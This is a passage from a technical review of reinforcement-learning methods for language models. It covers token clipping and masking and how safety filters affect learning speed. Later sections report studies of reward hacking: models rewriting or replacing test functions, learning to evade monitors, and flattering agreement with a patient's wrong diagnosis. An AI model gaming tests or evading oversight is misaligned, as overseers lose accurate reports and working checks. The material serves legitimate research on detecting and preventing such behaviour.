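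*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) keeps hard questions, which have a low success rate, more readily than easy questions with an equally low failure rate, because the hard ones are moving towards the informative range and the easy ones have already passed through it. This makes sense if the model improves steadily. But interference can make a model forget solutions it had learned, so even an easy question may be worth testing again.

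Postponing questions for long enough can also amount to removing them. Koyluoglu's curriculum never deletes a bin, yet it selected almost no questions that the untrained model had never solved. Compared with random selection, it made the model more reliable on problems within its reach but did not widen the range of problems it solved. Across the ten setups, the model solved 15.1 per cent of test problems in all 16 attempts, against 14.2 per cent with random selection. It solved 75.0 per cent at least once, against 75.5 per cent with random selection.

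A postponed task becomes useful only if something else raises the model's chance of solving it. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce one particular sentence and rewarded them only for success. A model that started with a success rate of about 3.5 per cent learned the task after 40 steps without progress, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5 per cent never learned it. The smaller model had no easier task to learn from first, whereas the agents in the maze experiments could build skills on easier levels before returning to the hard ones.

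## When the filter removes the discovery

A model that rarely solves a task can learn it only from its few successes, which a conservative filter can easily remove as noise. A first success usually contains steps that the model gave a low probability. It has a large advantage because the other attempts failed, and training on it would noticeably change the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, and a filter drops 90 per cent of the successes. If $p$ is the success rate and $k$ is the share of successes the filter keeps, then

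$$\text{expected wait for a usable success} = \frac{1}{p\,k}$$

The filter raises the average wait for a usable success from 1,000 attempts to 10,000. The chance of at least one usable success within 1,000 attempts falls from 63 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

The delay grows because each success makes the next one more likely. If learning from one success raises the success rate by 50 per cent, the model needs 12 successes to get from 0.1 per cent to above 10 per cent. That takes about 3,000 attempts without the filter and 30,000 with it. Under the bias and variance condition, a filter that keeps a tenth of the useful gradient must remove more than 99 per cent of the variance to break even.

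A filter on single tokens can remove a discovery from training while keeping almost all of the answer. Suppose a model solves a problem only when it writes "Wait" and rechecks a step, which it does 1 per cent of the time. If the filter masks "Wait", training still reinforces everything after it, so the model gets better at rechecking but no more likely to start.

### Clip-Higher and entropy collapse

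When the *DAPO* team first trained a 32-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO, entropy fell quickly and, for some questions, the model's sampled answers became nearly identical. After this kind of entropy collapse, a model rarely produces anything new, so training has few discoveries to reinforce.

*DAPO* attributes the problem partly to PPO's upper clipping limit. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 1 per cent stops being reinforced once it reaches 1.2 per cent. A token that starts at 90 per cent would have to reach an impossible 108 per cent, so the limit never affects it. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 20 per cent.

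The remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 0.28. The lower limit stays at 0.2, because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. Entropy stayed higher with this change, and the score on AIME 2024 rose from 36 to 38.

The extra room is tiny for a rare token. *UP* (2026) calculates that a token at 1 per cent can gain only 0.28 percentage points before its gradient vanishes. According to *BandPO* (2026), a rise of 40 percentage points would need an upper limit of about 5. But the limit resets with each batch of data. A token that reached its limit every round would go from 1 to 50 per cent in 22 rounds with an upper limit of 0.2, and in 16 rounds with 0.28.

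Clipping is also less severe than the filter in the opening example, because it cancels the gradient of a successful token only after that token's probability has risen. Training therefore still reinforces a discovery at first, but more slowly afterwards.

A badly chosen limit may also lower the model's final performance. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to long training runs of an eight-billion-parameter model. As they raised DAPO's upper limit, the level at which the curve flattened rose to a maximum and then fell.

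### Capping the weight instead of dropping the token

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a more severe case. GRPO did little to encourage long reasoning in this 456-billion-parameter model, and controlled tests suggested that clipping was the main cause. Words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often open a new line of reasoning, had low probabilities in the starting model. Their importance ratios tended to jump after the first update, so clipping removed them from later updates. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch and found Clip-Higher less effective in that setting.

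In PPO the ratio both scales each gradient and determines whether it counts at all, as *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) sets out. MiniMax's method, CISPO, keeps the scaling and removes the cut-off. Each token contributes

$$\min(\rho,\, c)\; \hat A \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

where $c$ is the cap on the ratio $\rho$. The table shows the factor in front of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ for advantages of +1 and −1, with PPO's usual limits and an illustrative cap of 2.

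| Token | Ratio | PPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a right answer, now three times as likely | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| In a wrong answer, now half as likely | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| In a wrong answer, now 900 times as likely | 900 | −900 | −2 |

CISPO therefore keeps more tokens than PPO but caps the extreme updates that PPO leaves unlimited. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the cap as a tradeoff that reduces variance but adds some bias.

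To test CISPO, MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B-base on DAPO's mathematics problems. CISPO matched DAPO's performance on AIME 2024 in half the training steps. Both methods used DAPO's dynamic sampling and length penalty, so the main difference was probably how they treated the ratios. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes later models trained with an adapted version of CISPO.

Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO had a much smaller advantage at larger scale. They built a complete training recipe around CISPO, then swapped in DAPO's loss and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. Both versions approached about the same final performance. The exponent that measures how steeply performance rises with compute was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO. If both runs took the same compute to make half of their total gain, reaching 90 per cent of the gain would take 3.0 times that compute with CISPO and 3.5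 times with DAPO. CISPO was also easier to tune, since caps of 4, 5 and 8 worked about equally well.

Without the cut-off, a method that reuses a batch many times can keep pushing the model in the same direction and go too far. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* reports results for a three-billion-parameter model trained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. With two updates per batch, CISPO scored 74.25 and DAPO 73.27. With 16 updates, CISPO fell to 55.12 while DAPO reached 74.38. On mathematics with a larger model, however, CISPO's score fell slightly less than DAPO's.

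### Protecting rare tokens in wrong answers

Wrong answers can also make a model lose a useful token. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question and one is right. The right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. A rare token that appears in one of the eight answers and has no effect on success gets a large push up one time in eight and a small push down the other seven times, so the pushes cancel on average. If a filter drops 90 per cent of the large pushes, the average becomes −0.30, and training gradually removes the token even though it is harmless.

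A model can also lose a useful token by chance, without a filter. After a few unlucky penalties, it may hardly ever sample the token, so it has little opportunity to correct the mistake. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu et al., 2025) found that GRPO suppressed words such as "wait" and "perhaps" in uncertain contexts, until the model used them mainly where it was already confident.

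Their method, Lp-Reg, protects such words in two steps:

1. It makes a cleaned copy of the model's next-token probabilities. Tokens with less than 2 per cent of the top token's probability get zero, and the rest scale up to fill the gap.
2. It penalises the KL divergence of the model from this copy, but only at positions where the sampled token was among the least likely in the batch, survived the cleaning and belonged to an answer with a negative advantage.

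If the top token has a probability of 0.9, the cut-off is 0.018. The word "wait", at 0.03, is above the cut-off, so a penalty protects it by growing without limit as its probability approaches zero. An irrelevant word at 0.001 is below the cut-off and gets no protection.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Each method ran for about 1,000 batches on the smaller model and 800 on the larger, or stopped early if it collapsed.

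| Method | Updates per batch | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen2.5-32B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 51.13 | 47.29 |
| Clip-Higher | 8 | 56.16 | 51.48 |
| Lp-Reg | 8 | 57.08 | 50.60 |
| GRPO | 1 | 57.43 | 48.56 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 1 | 50.40 | 23.32 |
| Highest-entropy 20 per cent | 1 | 57.51 | 50.73 |
| Lp-Reg | 1 | 60.17 | 52.54 |

With fresh data, Lp-Reg beat the next-best method by 2.66 points on the 14-billion-parameter model and 1.81 on the larger one. With eight updates per batch, it had no clear lead. These comparisons use each method's best score during training. In a separate run, Lp-Reg kept the larger model stable for 3,000 steps, which took 81,204 GPU-hours.

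On the smaller model, plain GRPO gained 6.3 points from making one update per batch instead of eight. With a single update, PPO's clipping removes nothing, but the data is also fresher, so clipping may account for only part of the difference.

Keeping every rare token would be a mistake. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading out its probabilities, made irrelevant words more common, and training collapsed sooner. Lp-Reg protects discoveries only because it includes its own filter. When Huang and colleagues removed that filter, entropy exploded and performance collapsed.

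High entropy isn't a reliable sign of useful exploration either. Khatri and colleagues compared two runs with different batch sizes. Entropy followed nearly the same path in both, but the run with larger batches did much better on other tests.

### Dampening rare tokens without removing them

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, start from the same problem as STAPO, that a correct answer can contain mistakes which training then rewards. Their method, TACO, reduces the reward for a suspicious token but never removes it. It scores each token by

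$$r = \ln \alpha - \ln p - H$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $H$ is the entropy at its position and $\alpha$ is 0.01. A token has a positive score only if it is much more surprising than the average token at that position. In an answer with a positive advantage, its advantage is then multiplied by

$$w = 1 - \lambda\left(1 - e^{-r}\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.9$$

A token with a probability of 0.02 per cent keeps about 12 per cent of its advantage if the model gave almost all the probability to another token, and 46 per cent if the entropy was 3. No token keeps less than 10 per cent.

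Lou and colleagues tested TACO on six mathematics and two science benchmarks. Each average below comes from three training runs, and the GRPO baseline already included Clip-Higher.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.63 | 40.55 | 44.09 |
| Weaker updates from rare tokens | 29.62 | 41.65 | 44.30 |
| STAPO | 29.30 | 41.61 | 44.90 |
| TACO | 31.83 | 43.79 | 46.30 |

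On a fourth model, Olmo-3-1025-7B, TACO raised the average from 43.96 to 46.59. When Lou and colleagues doubled the length of training on the two smallest models, GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off and then declined, while TACO's kept rising. The results do not include the number of steps saved.

The most useful test kept TACO's rule for choosing tokens but set the chosen tokens' reward to zero. On the smallest model, this scored 29.13, while keeping part of the reward scored 31.70. Removing the reward was still slightly better than plain GRPO, so the rule does find harmful tokens, but most of the gain came from leaving some reward in place. Reducing the reward of randomly chosen tokens by the same amounts scored 27.03, worse than plain GRPO.

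In the opening example, giving every success a weight of 10 per cent would produce the same average push as keeping one success in ten at full weight. But the learner would get its first push after 1,000 attempts instead of 10,000, and the total push would vary less. Always dropping the same kind of token is even worse, because the average push on those tokens is zero however long training lasts.

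### Why masking can still work

Adding one filter and loosening another can both help within a single recipe. DAPO masks cut-off answers, which removes some undeserved penalties. It also loosens the clipping limit, which restores rewards for tokens in good answers. Each change raised its score.

How much a filter removes matters less than how hard the task is. CARM masked more than half of all answers and still improved results. Suppose a model solves a question a quarter of the time, and a filter drops half of its answers regardless of whether they are right. A group of 16 answers still has an 88 per cent chance of containing a correct answer that survives the filter. If the model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, the same filter cuts that chance from 1.6 to 0.8 per cent. Filters that reject an answer for a single extreme token make the problem worse because they reject long answers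 more often.

STAPO masks fewer than one token in 10,000, but it could still mask a discovery, since discoveries may be just as rare. Its better protection is that it keeps improbable tokens where the model was uncertain. The TACO tests support that choice, since a version that considered only probability scored 29.80, about two points below the full method.

The timing of filtering matters because a model has more to discover early in training. Early performance fell when Lou and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 0.1, which made TACO treat many more tokens as suspicious. It is therefore sensible that ReF-ER, the replay filter for robot control, narrows its band as training proceeds.

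The likely cause of an outlier depends on the age of the data. A surprising token in a fresh answer is something the current policy just tried, whereas an extreme ratio in an old answer may only reflect drift. DeepSeek's mask and CARM address this drift, so their success isn't evidence against keeping fresh discoveries. CISPO's performance fell on Countdown, so its success elsewhere doesn't show that clipping is useless.

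### Conditions for a slow-down

The risk is clearest when rewards are sparse, because the model has few successes to lose. But this assumes the reward is reliable. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the checker accepts one wrong answer in 200. Only about a sixth of the accepted answers are then correct. A filter that drops surprising accepted answers would mostly remove errors, which might be worth the slower learning.

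A filter also helps less when updates are already small and steady because of large batches, a low learning rate or fresh data. Little noise is left to remove, but discarding a success still does just as much harm.

Finally, a filter can remove discoveries if it responds only to surprise, because it then treats mistakes and discoveries alike. Accounting for the model's uncertainty helps, except where the model was confident in a wrong step. Influence scores have a similar weakness when they measure effects only one round ahead, because some records that seem harmful at first help later.

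### Keeping the signal

Capping the ratio limits the influence of old data but leaves a fresh success at full weight, because its ratio is 1. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it, treats successes and failures differently. It gives successful answers full weight however far the policy has moved. For failures it caps the ratio at 1, so a wrong answer that the policy is now half as likely to give counts half as much. The drawback is that a wrong answer mistakenly accepted as correct also keeps its full weight.

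A second check can separate discoveries from accidents. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of single tokens by generating continuations from just before and just after each one and comparing the success rates. The paper uses this method to study training, but a filter could apply it to the few tokens it is about to drop. If a token raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, then 32 continuations from just after it have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one success, compared with 3 per cent for 32 continuations from just before it. Generating these 64 continuations for every token would take far too much compute, but it may be practical for a rare first success.

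Delaying the update is another option. Cheng and colleagues found that a token's probability often moves against its own advantage, because updates from the same token elsewhere in the batch push it in the opposite direction. Updates to tokens common to right and wrong answers largely cancel, which leaves the net update concentrated on what distinguishes the right ones. But when successes were scarce, the tokens that training made more likely were hardly more valuable than those it made less likely, and sometimes less valuable. A lone success is still worth keeping, although it is hard to tell from it which tokens mattered.

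Cheng and colleagues therefore collected answers until right and wrong ones each made up a minimum share of the batch before updating the policy. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 31.9 to 35.5 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 49.1 to 50.1 for a 4-billion-parameter model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B it rose from 37.8 to 42.4, though the ordinary run had collapsed. Keeping all answers to the same question in one update raised these averages further, to 36.1, 50.8 and 45.0.

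The method discards some answers to reach the right balance, so it can improve results per update without improving results per answer. Filling a batch can also take many attempts. If a batch of 64 had to contain 16 successes, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would need about 16,000 attempts to fill it. If the model kept training on other tasks in the meantime, the stored successes would become outdated, and a filter that rejects drifted data might then remove them.

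## What this means for the tradeoff between safety and capability

Many people who work on AI safety expect a safety measure to make a system less capable, slower or more expensive. They call these drawbacks the alignment tax, where alignment means that a system does what its developers intend. If a filter made a model safer and also helped it learn faster, the tax would be negative.

Measuring the tax means comparing two systems that differ only in the safety measure. If a model reaches a certain skill level in 100 hours without a filter and in 120 hours with one, the tax on time is 20 per cent. The same filter can tax each resource differently. On Ant, for example, RINSE needed less experience than ordinary PPO but slightly more time.

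### The case for a negative tax

The usual example of a negative tax is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a language model for answers that people prefer. It made chatbots less likely to give dangerous advice and better at following instructions. Supporters argue that even developers who care little about safety would adopt such methods, because the methods improve their products.

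Critics reply that a chatbot that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so a single improvement can make it both more useful and more aligned. Training for safety may still lower capability compared with training on helpfulness ratings alone. Suppose a model scores 60 without human feedback, 70 with feedback on both helpfulness and harm, and 72 with feedback on helpfulness alone. The safer model scores 10 points higher than the one trained without feedback, but 2 points lower than the one trained only for helpfulness.

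Spending on safety also has an opportunity cost, since the money might have bought a larger improvement elsewhere. A method that makes today's systems both safer and more capable could bring both safe and dangerous advanced systems closer, without making the safe ones easier to build than the dangerous ones.

Most experiments compare training with a filter to training without one, but a developer who wanted only speed would use the filter that made training fastest. By that stricter standard, a safety filter sacrifices no speed only if training with it is just as fast.

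### Removing examples of cheating

A filter speeds up learning when it removes a lot of noise and little useful gradient. It improves safety when it removes updates that teach harmful behaviour. One filter can do both if the harmful behaviour also makes the model worse at its task.

Reward hacking often fits this description. A model hacks its reward when it scores well without doing what its developers intended, for example by rewriting the tests that check its code. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small environment where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file with the puzzle and the file with the test. Its reward depends on whether the test passes, and the researchers separately check whether the answer is right.

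Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned several models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. All of the solutions had passed the test, but about 1.2 per cent had done so by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat when it went straight to reinforcement learning, but when it was fine-tuned on these solutions first, it ended up cheating in 96 per cent of its answers. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout. The model then solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

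This small filter improved both safety and capability. It required an exact check of every solution, but only once, before reinforcement learning began. A strict instruction not to modify the tests suppressed cheating but reduced honest success to zero, whereas honest success kept rising under a penalty for cheating.

As cheating spread, the training reward rose while honest success collapsed, so a learning curve based on the training reward would have made the cheating model look like a fast learner.

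### Limiting drift from a trusted model

A KL budget limits how far training can move a model from a version its developers trust. The developers could start with a small budget, test the result, and allow more divergence as they gain confidence. Staying close to the starting model may also protect its abilities, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting closely followed this divergence.

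Limiting each update separately does not enforce such a budget. Suppose a robot draws its actions from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and training shifts the mean by $d$. The KL divergence is $d^2/2\sigma^2$, so a shift of $0.14\sigma$ gives a divergence of about 0.01. After 100 such shifts in the same direction, the separate divergences add up to about 1, but the divergence from the original policy is about 100 because it grows with the square of the distance. PPO-style clipping could allow every one of these updates.

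Even a limit on total divergence can allow harm, because a dangerous change may affect only a few choices. If a model may diverge from the trusted model by 0.01 per token on average, it may diverge by 10 over a 1,000-token answer. That is enough for it to always follow a plan that the trusted model would follow with probability $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. Training that searches for reward might find such a plan, though random drift rarely would.

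*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) develops a theoretical version of this concern. The base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, meaning that it weighs many hypotheses about how that policy behaves. Because the predictor is uncertain, it can give some probability to actions the trusted policy would never take. Cohen and colleagues show that a KL constraint to such a predictor does not reliably control an advanced agent.

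They think current systems are too weak to show this failure exactly, but they found some supporting evidence when they fine-tuned a language model. They propose a theoretical alternative, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which would rule out actions that the trusted policy might not take.

A penalty on distance can also fail to separate cheating from improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, examined this in four small grid games. They scored each policy by

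$$F = J - \lambda D$$

where $J$ is the reward it receives, $D$ measures how far its behaviour lies from that of a safe policy, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the safe policy earns 10, the best honest policy earns 50 at a distance of 2, and a hacking policy earns 200 at a distance of 3. The honest policy beats the safe one only if $\lambda$ is below 20, but it beats the hacking policy only if $\lambda$ is above 150. No single penalty ranks the honest policy first.

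In one game, Rocks and Diamonds, no suitable $\lambda$ existed for any of the ten training runs. In Box Moving, a suitable $\lambda$ existed for zero to six of the ten runs, depending on how Opryshko and colleagues derived the policies and measured distance.

A more selective constraint may avoid this problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises KL divergence only on the prompt, which keeps the model's predictions for the task description close to the original while leaving the answer free to change. On three tasks, hacking stayed below 3 per cent, compared with up to 100 per cent under ordinary training, and accuracy was equal or better.

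### Approving rollouts before training on them

In consent-based reinforcement learning, a 2026 proposal, a model reviews each rollout before it is used for training. The reviewer is a frozen copy of the model being trained, saved before reinforcement learning began, so its standards can't drift. Later copies could review the same rollouts, and developers would investigate any disagreement. The proposal aims to catch strategies that earn high reward but that the original model would reject. Reviewing takes extra compute, and a frozen reviewer may miss harm that it lacks the concepts to recognise.

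One comment on the idea treats it as ordinary reinforcement learning with an added reward of zero for approval and minus infinity for rejection. The two are not equivalent, because a discarded rollout contributes no gradient while a penalty produces one. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a coding problem, of which one solves it honestly, one cheats and passes the test, and six fail. GRPO would give these advantages:

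| Treatment of the cheating answer | Honest success | Each failure | Cheating answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1, as if it were correct | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| Dropped before computing advantages | 2.45 | −0.41 | No gradient |
| Reward of 0 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Reward of −100 | 0.40 | 0.37 | −2.65 |

Dropping a cheating answer stops training from reinforcing it but doesn't discourage cheating. Giving it a reward of zero treats it like any other failure. A huge penalty strongly discourages cheating, but it also makes the difference between right and wrong answers tiny by comparison, so training reinforces wrong answers almost as much as right ones. A reward of minus infinity would leave the advantages undefined.

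Filtering does resemble a reward in one respect, because both make training favour rollouts that look good to the reviewer, whether or not they are good.

### Dropping cheats or penalising them

*Steering RL Training* compared the two treatments while training Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to solve programming problems. A loophole let the model replace the function that tested its code. With no safeguard, the trained model cheated on about 79 per cent of evaluation problems.

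When a perfect detector identified cheating answers, a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer cancelled what the cheat had earned and kept cheating at about zero. When the cheating answers were dropped instead, cheating rose slowly to 0.9 per cent. With either treatment, the model solved more problems than one trained with the loophole closed. This is evidence that safety measures can improve capability, although each result comes from only three training runs and the researchers could not explain the improvement.

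Making the detector less accurate, by flipping some of its labels at random, led to a tradeoff. Penalizing flagged answers still suppressed cheating better than dropping them did, but it did more damage to programming skill, because a mistaken penalty discourages a good answer while mistakenly dropping one only wastes it.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) followed up in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* with ten runs per setting and more realistic detectors, which models often learned to evade. Dropping flagged answers helped when the detector read the model's internal activity, but not when another language model judged the answers.

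Wong and colleagues' improved methods worked well on a medical task in which the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. One version cut this behaviour by 22.4 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Another cut it by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy. But across all their experiments, they conclude that no method fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance.

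Large training runs can also correct the reward instead of dropping the rollout. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) sets the reward of confirmed cheating rollouts to zero and then recomputes the group's advantages, as in the third row of the table. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2 per cent throughout training, but that figure leaves out any cheating the grader missed.

### When honest answers still teach cheating

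The slow rise to 0.9 per cent is puzzling because the filter had removed every cheating answer. *Steering RL Training* attributes the rise to answers that solved the problem correctly but also tried to replace the test function. The detector did not count these answers as cheating, so training reinforced the attempt along with the solution.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* found a stronger effect in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one test was wrong and told it to pass the tests even if that required a special case. They kept only the honest solutions and fine-tuned the model on them without the instruction. The model then cheated more often on new problems of the same kind. Cheating fell when the instruction stayed in the training prompts.

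The likely cause is the reasoning before the honest answers. Half of the reasoning traces included a mention of the tests, and 32 per cent included a stated intention to pass them. Training on these traces taught the model to think about passing tests even when nobody had asked it to.

The experiment used only 146 training examples and a deliberately changed prompt, and the researchers don't think it explains cheating in leading models. The effect also depended on how often the model cheated before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same data. Still, a filter that judges only the final answer can let harmful habits through, so a reviewer in consent-based training would have to judge the reasoning as well.

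### Telling a hack from a breakthrough

A filter based on the size of an update can't distinguish a reward hack from a real discovery. If only one of eight answers passes the tests, its advantage is 2.65 whether the model solved the problem or rewrote the tests, so a filter that drops large updates would remove it in either case. If the filter lets the hack through and cheating spreads to seven of the eight answers, each has an advantage of only 0.38. Those updates are small enough to pass the filter, but together they reinforce the cheating.

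Opryshko and colleagues built a filter that looks at what a record would teach instead. Their method, MCVL, works with agents that learn from a replay buffer:

1. The agent predicts the reward of each new transition. If the prediction is close to the actual reward, it stores the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without.
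3. It simulates the behaviour of both copies and scores them with its current estimates of rewards and values.
4. It stores the transition only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

MCVL needs some initial experience without hacking, so that the agent's estimates reflect the intended task. For the grid games, this experience came from versions without the loophole. For three robot-control tasks, random actions were enough because they rarely triggered the hack.

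In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards. In one version, a button at the bottom gives a misleading reward of 5, and pressing it repeatedly moves the box down. In another, the same reward is at the top, where collecting it does not interfere with the task. MCVL rejected the transitions that led to hacking in the first version and accepted every transition in the second. In the first version, a simpler filter that dropped every transition with a surprising reward also discarded useful data and did not reach the best performance.

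MCVL avoided hacking in all seven tasks and performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. In three of the four grid games, it learned faster than that agent. Opryshko and colleagues hypothesize that rejecting transitions that would cause large changes early in training creates an implicit curriculum. Restarting the episode after each rejection could also explain some of the speed-up, because it changes which data the agent collects.

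Much of the protection may also come from the initial experience. In a control, the researchers froze the reward model after this first stage and trained an agent on its predictions without any filter. That agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. But in Absent Supervisor, where an agent should avoid a forbidden shortcut even when nobody is watching, the control agent learned to hack and its true performance collapsed, which the filter prevented.

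Neither rejecting transitions nor giving them a large negative reward is always safer. Rejecting them worked better with MCVL, but the opposite was true with language models. The reason seems specific to MCVL. Punished transitions stay in the buffer and make both copies less likely to try the hack, which makes it harder to predict what they would learn from a new hacking transition.

Training on the robot tasks also took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with the filter as with the ordinary algorithm.

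### Harm from small updates

MCVL needed to look more than one gradient step ahead. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy only before and after a single step, the check did not reliably prevent hacking. One step barely changes behaviour, and by the time the agent starts to hack, its value estimates are already higher for the hack.

If the agent's estimate of a policy's true reward is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, MCVL is guaranteed to reject any transition that would lower the true reward by more than $2\epsilon$. It can still accept smaller losses, and the guarantee doesn't limit their total. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, each accepted transition could lower the true reward by up to 0.2, so 50 of them could lower it by up to 10.

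The estimate may also contain the flaw the filter is meant to catch. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle and collect boosts instead of finishing the race. If the reward model has learned to assign high value to boosts, MCVL will not filter out this behaviour.

Making honest success more common can help, because cheating increases reward most when the model rarely earns it honestly. Wong and colleagues replaced some of their programming problems with easier ones, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20 to 49 per cent. Without a detector, the share of runs in which the model learned to cheat fell from 100 to 60 per cent. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on average. Among the models that learned to cheat, those trained with the easier problems scored about 4 points higher on the same test.

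Choosing easier tasks can therefore improve both safety and capability. But when Wong and colleagues trained a model to write biographies, using a detector that read the model's internal activity, easier tasks made hacking slightly worse.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A safety filter can also stop an agent from taking a dangerous action, before any data exists. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested this with a simulated drone that learned to fly a figure of eight using PPO. The drone had to stay within limits on position, speed and tilt. Before each action, the filter used a model of the drone's motion to check whether the action could lead to a violation. If so, the filter replaced it with the closest safe action.

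The full method also penalised the agent in proportion to each correction and started episodes only from states that the filter had certified as safe. It cut violations from 83 per cent of training steps to 0.2 per cent. It needed 40 per cent as many interactions as plain PPO to pass a return of 200, and about 56 per cent as many as PPO with a tuned penalty for violations.

This filter changes the agent's experience, whereas the filters in earlier sections drop some of it. The agent learns what happens after the corrected action and spends little time in states from which it can't recover.

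Learning from fewer steps did not always take less time. In the basic simulator, each training step took about five times as long with the filter, so reaching the same return in 40 per cent of the steps would take about twice as long. In a more detailed simulator, the filter made each step only 14 per cent longer, so the same reduction in steps would cut training to less than half the usual time. The filter would be even more worthwhile on a real drone, where each flight takes time and each crash is expensive.

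The final scores show how the choice of baseline changes the tax:

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| PPO, small penalty for violations | 208 | 229 |
| Safe training, moderate penalty for corrections | 214 | 31 |
| Safe training, larger penalty for corrections | 211 | 211 |

Training with the filter gives the best result if the drone must obey the limits, but ordinary PPO does better if the drone may ignore them, because the ideal path extends slightly beyond the permitted area. Obeying the limits reduces the return by about 7 per cent compared with the best unrestricted agent.

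The agent in the third row had also come to rely on the filter and performed badly without it. A larger penalty for corrections restored its average return, but every agent still broke some of the limits without the filter. An engineer who used the filter only to speed up training could therefore end up with an unsafe drone.

### Safety training that costs capability

Safety training can also damage skills unrelated to the harmful behaviour. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, treat this as a form of forgetting. Their method, NSPO, projects the safety gradient into the null space of general tasks, keeping only the part of the update that should leave those tasks unaffected.

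With a single general task, the calculation is simple. If $s$ is the gradient that improves safety and $t$ is the gradient that improves the task, the projected update is

$$s' = s - \frac{s \cdot t}{|t|^2}\, t$$

Suppose the task gradient is $t = (1, 0)$ and the safety gradient is $s = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot product is −0.6, so the original safety update would harm the task. The projected update, $(0, 0.8)$, leaves the task unchanged to first order but achieves only 64 per cent of the original update's immediate gain in safety. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the projected update would be zero.

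Niu and colleagues report strong safety results without a loss of accuracy in mathematics, programming or following instructions. Their method needed only 40 per cent of the examples in a public safety dataset and no large set of general tasks mixed in. The success of the projection suggests that much of the capability lost to safety training in these tests was lost through avoidable interference, although it doesn't rule out tasks where safety and capability conflict directly.

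The tradeoff is harder to avoid in supervised fine-tuning with limited safety data. The aim is selective generalisation, where a model learns a useful skill from its training data without also learning an unwanted trait. If developers just add a few safety examples, the model can learn those examples and still misbehave elsewhere. Weighting the examples heavily enough to prevent this can make the model learn less of the main task. A KL penalty on the safety examples tends to give a better balance than mixing them in, but it doesn't remove the tradeoff.

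Improving safety therefore does not always reduce capability. Removing a few cheating examples made the model in *Countdown-Code* both more honest and better at its task, while the drone had to give up some performance to stay within its limits.

Faster learning is not evidence of safety. The filter that Hu and colleagues used made a language model less toxic sooner because the reward favoured non-toxic text. If the reward had favoured cheating, the same filter could have helped the model learn to cheat sooner.
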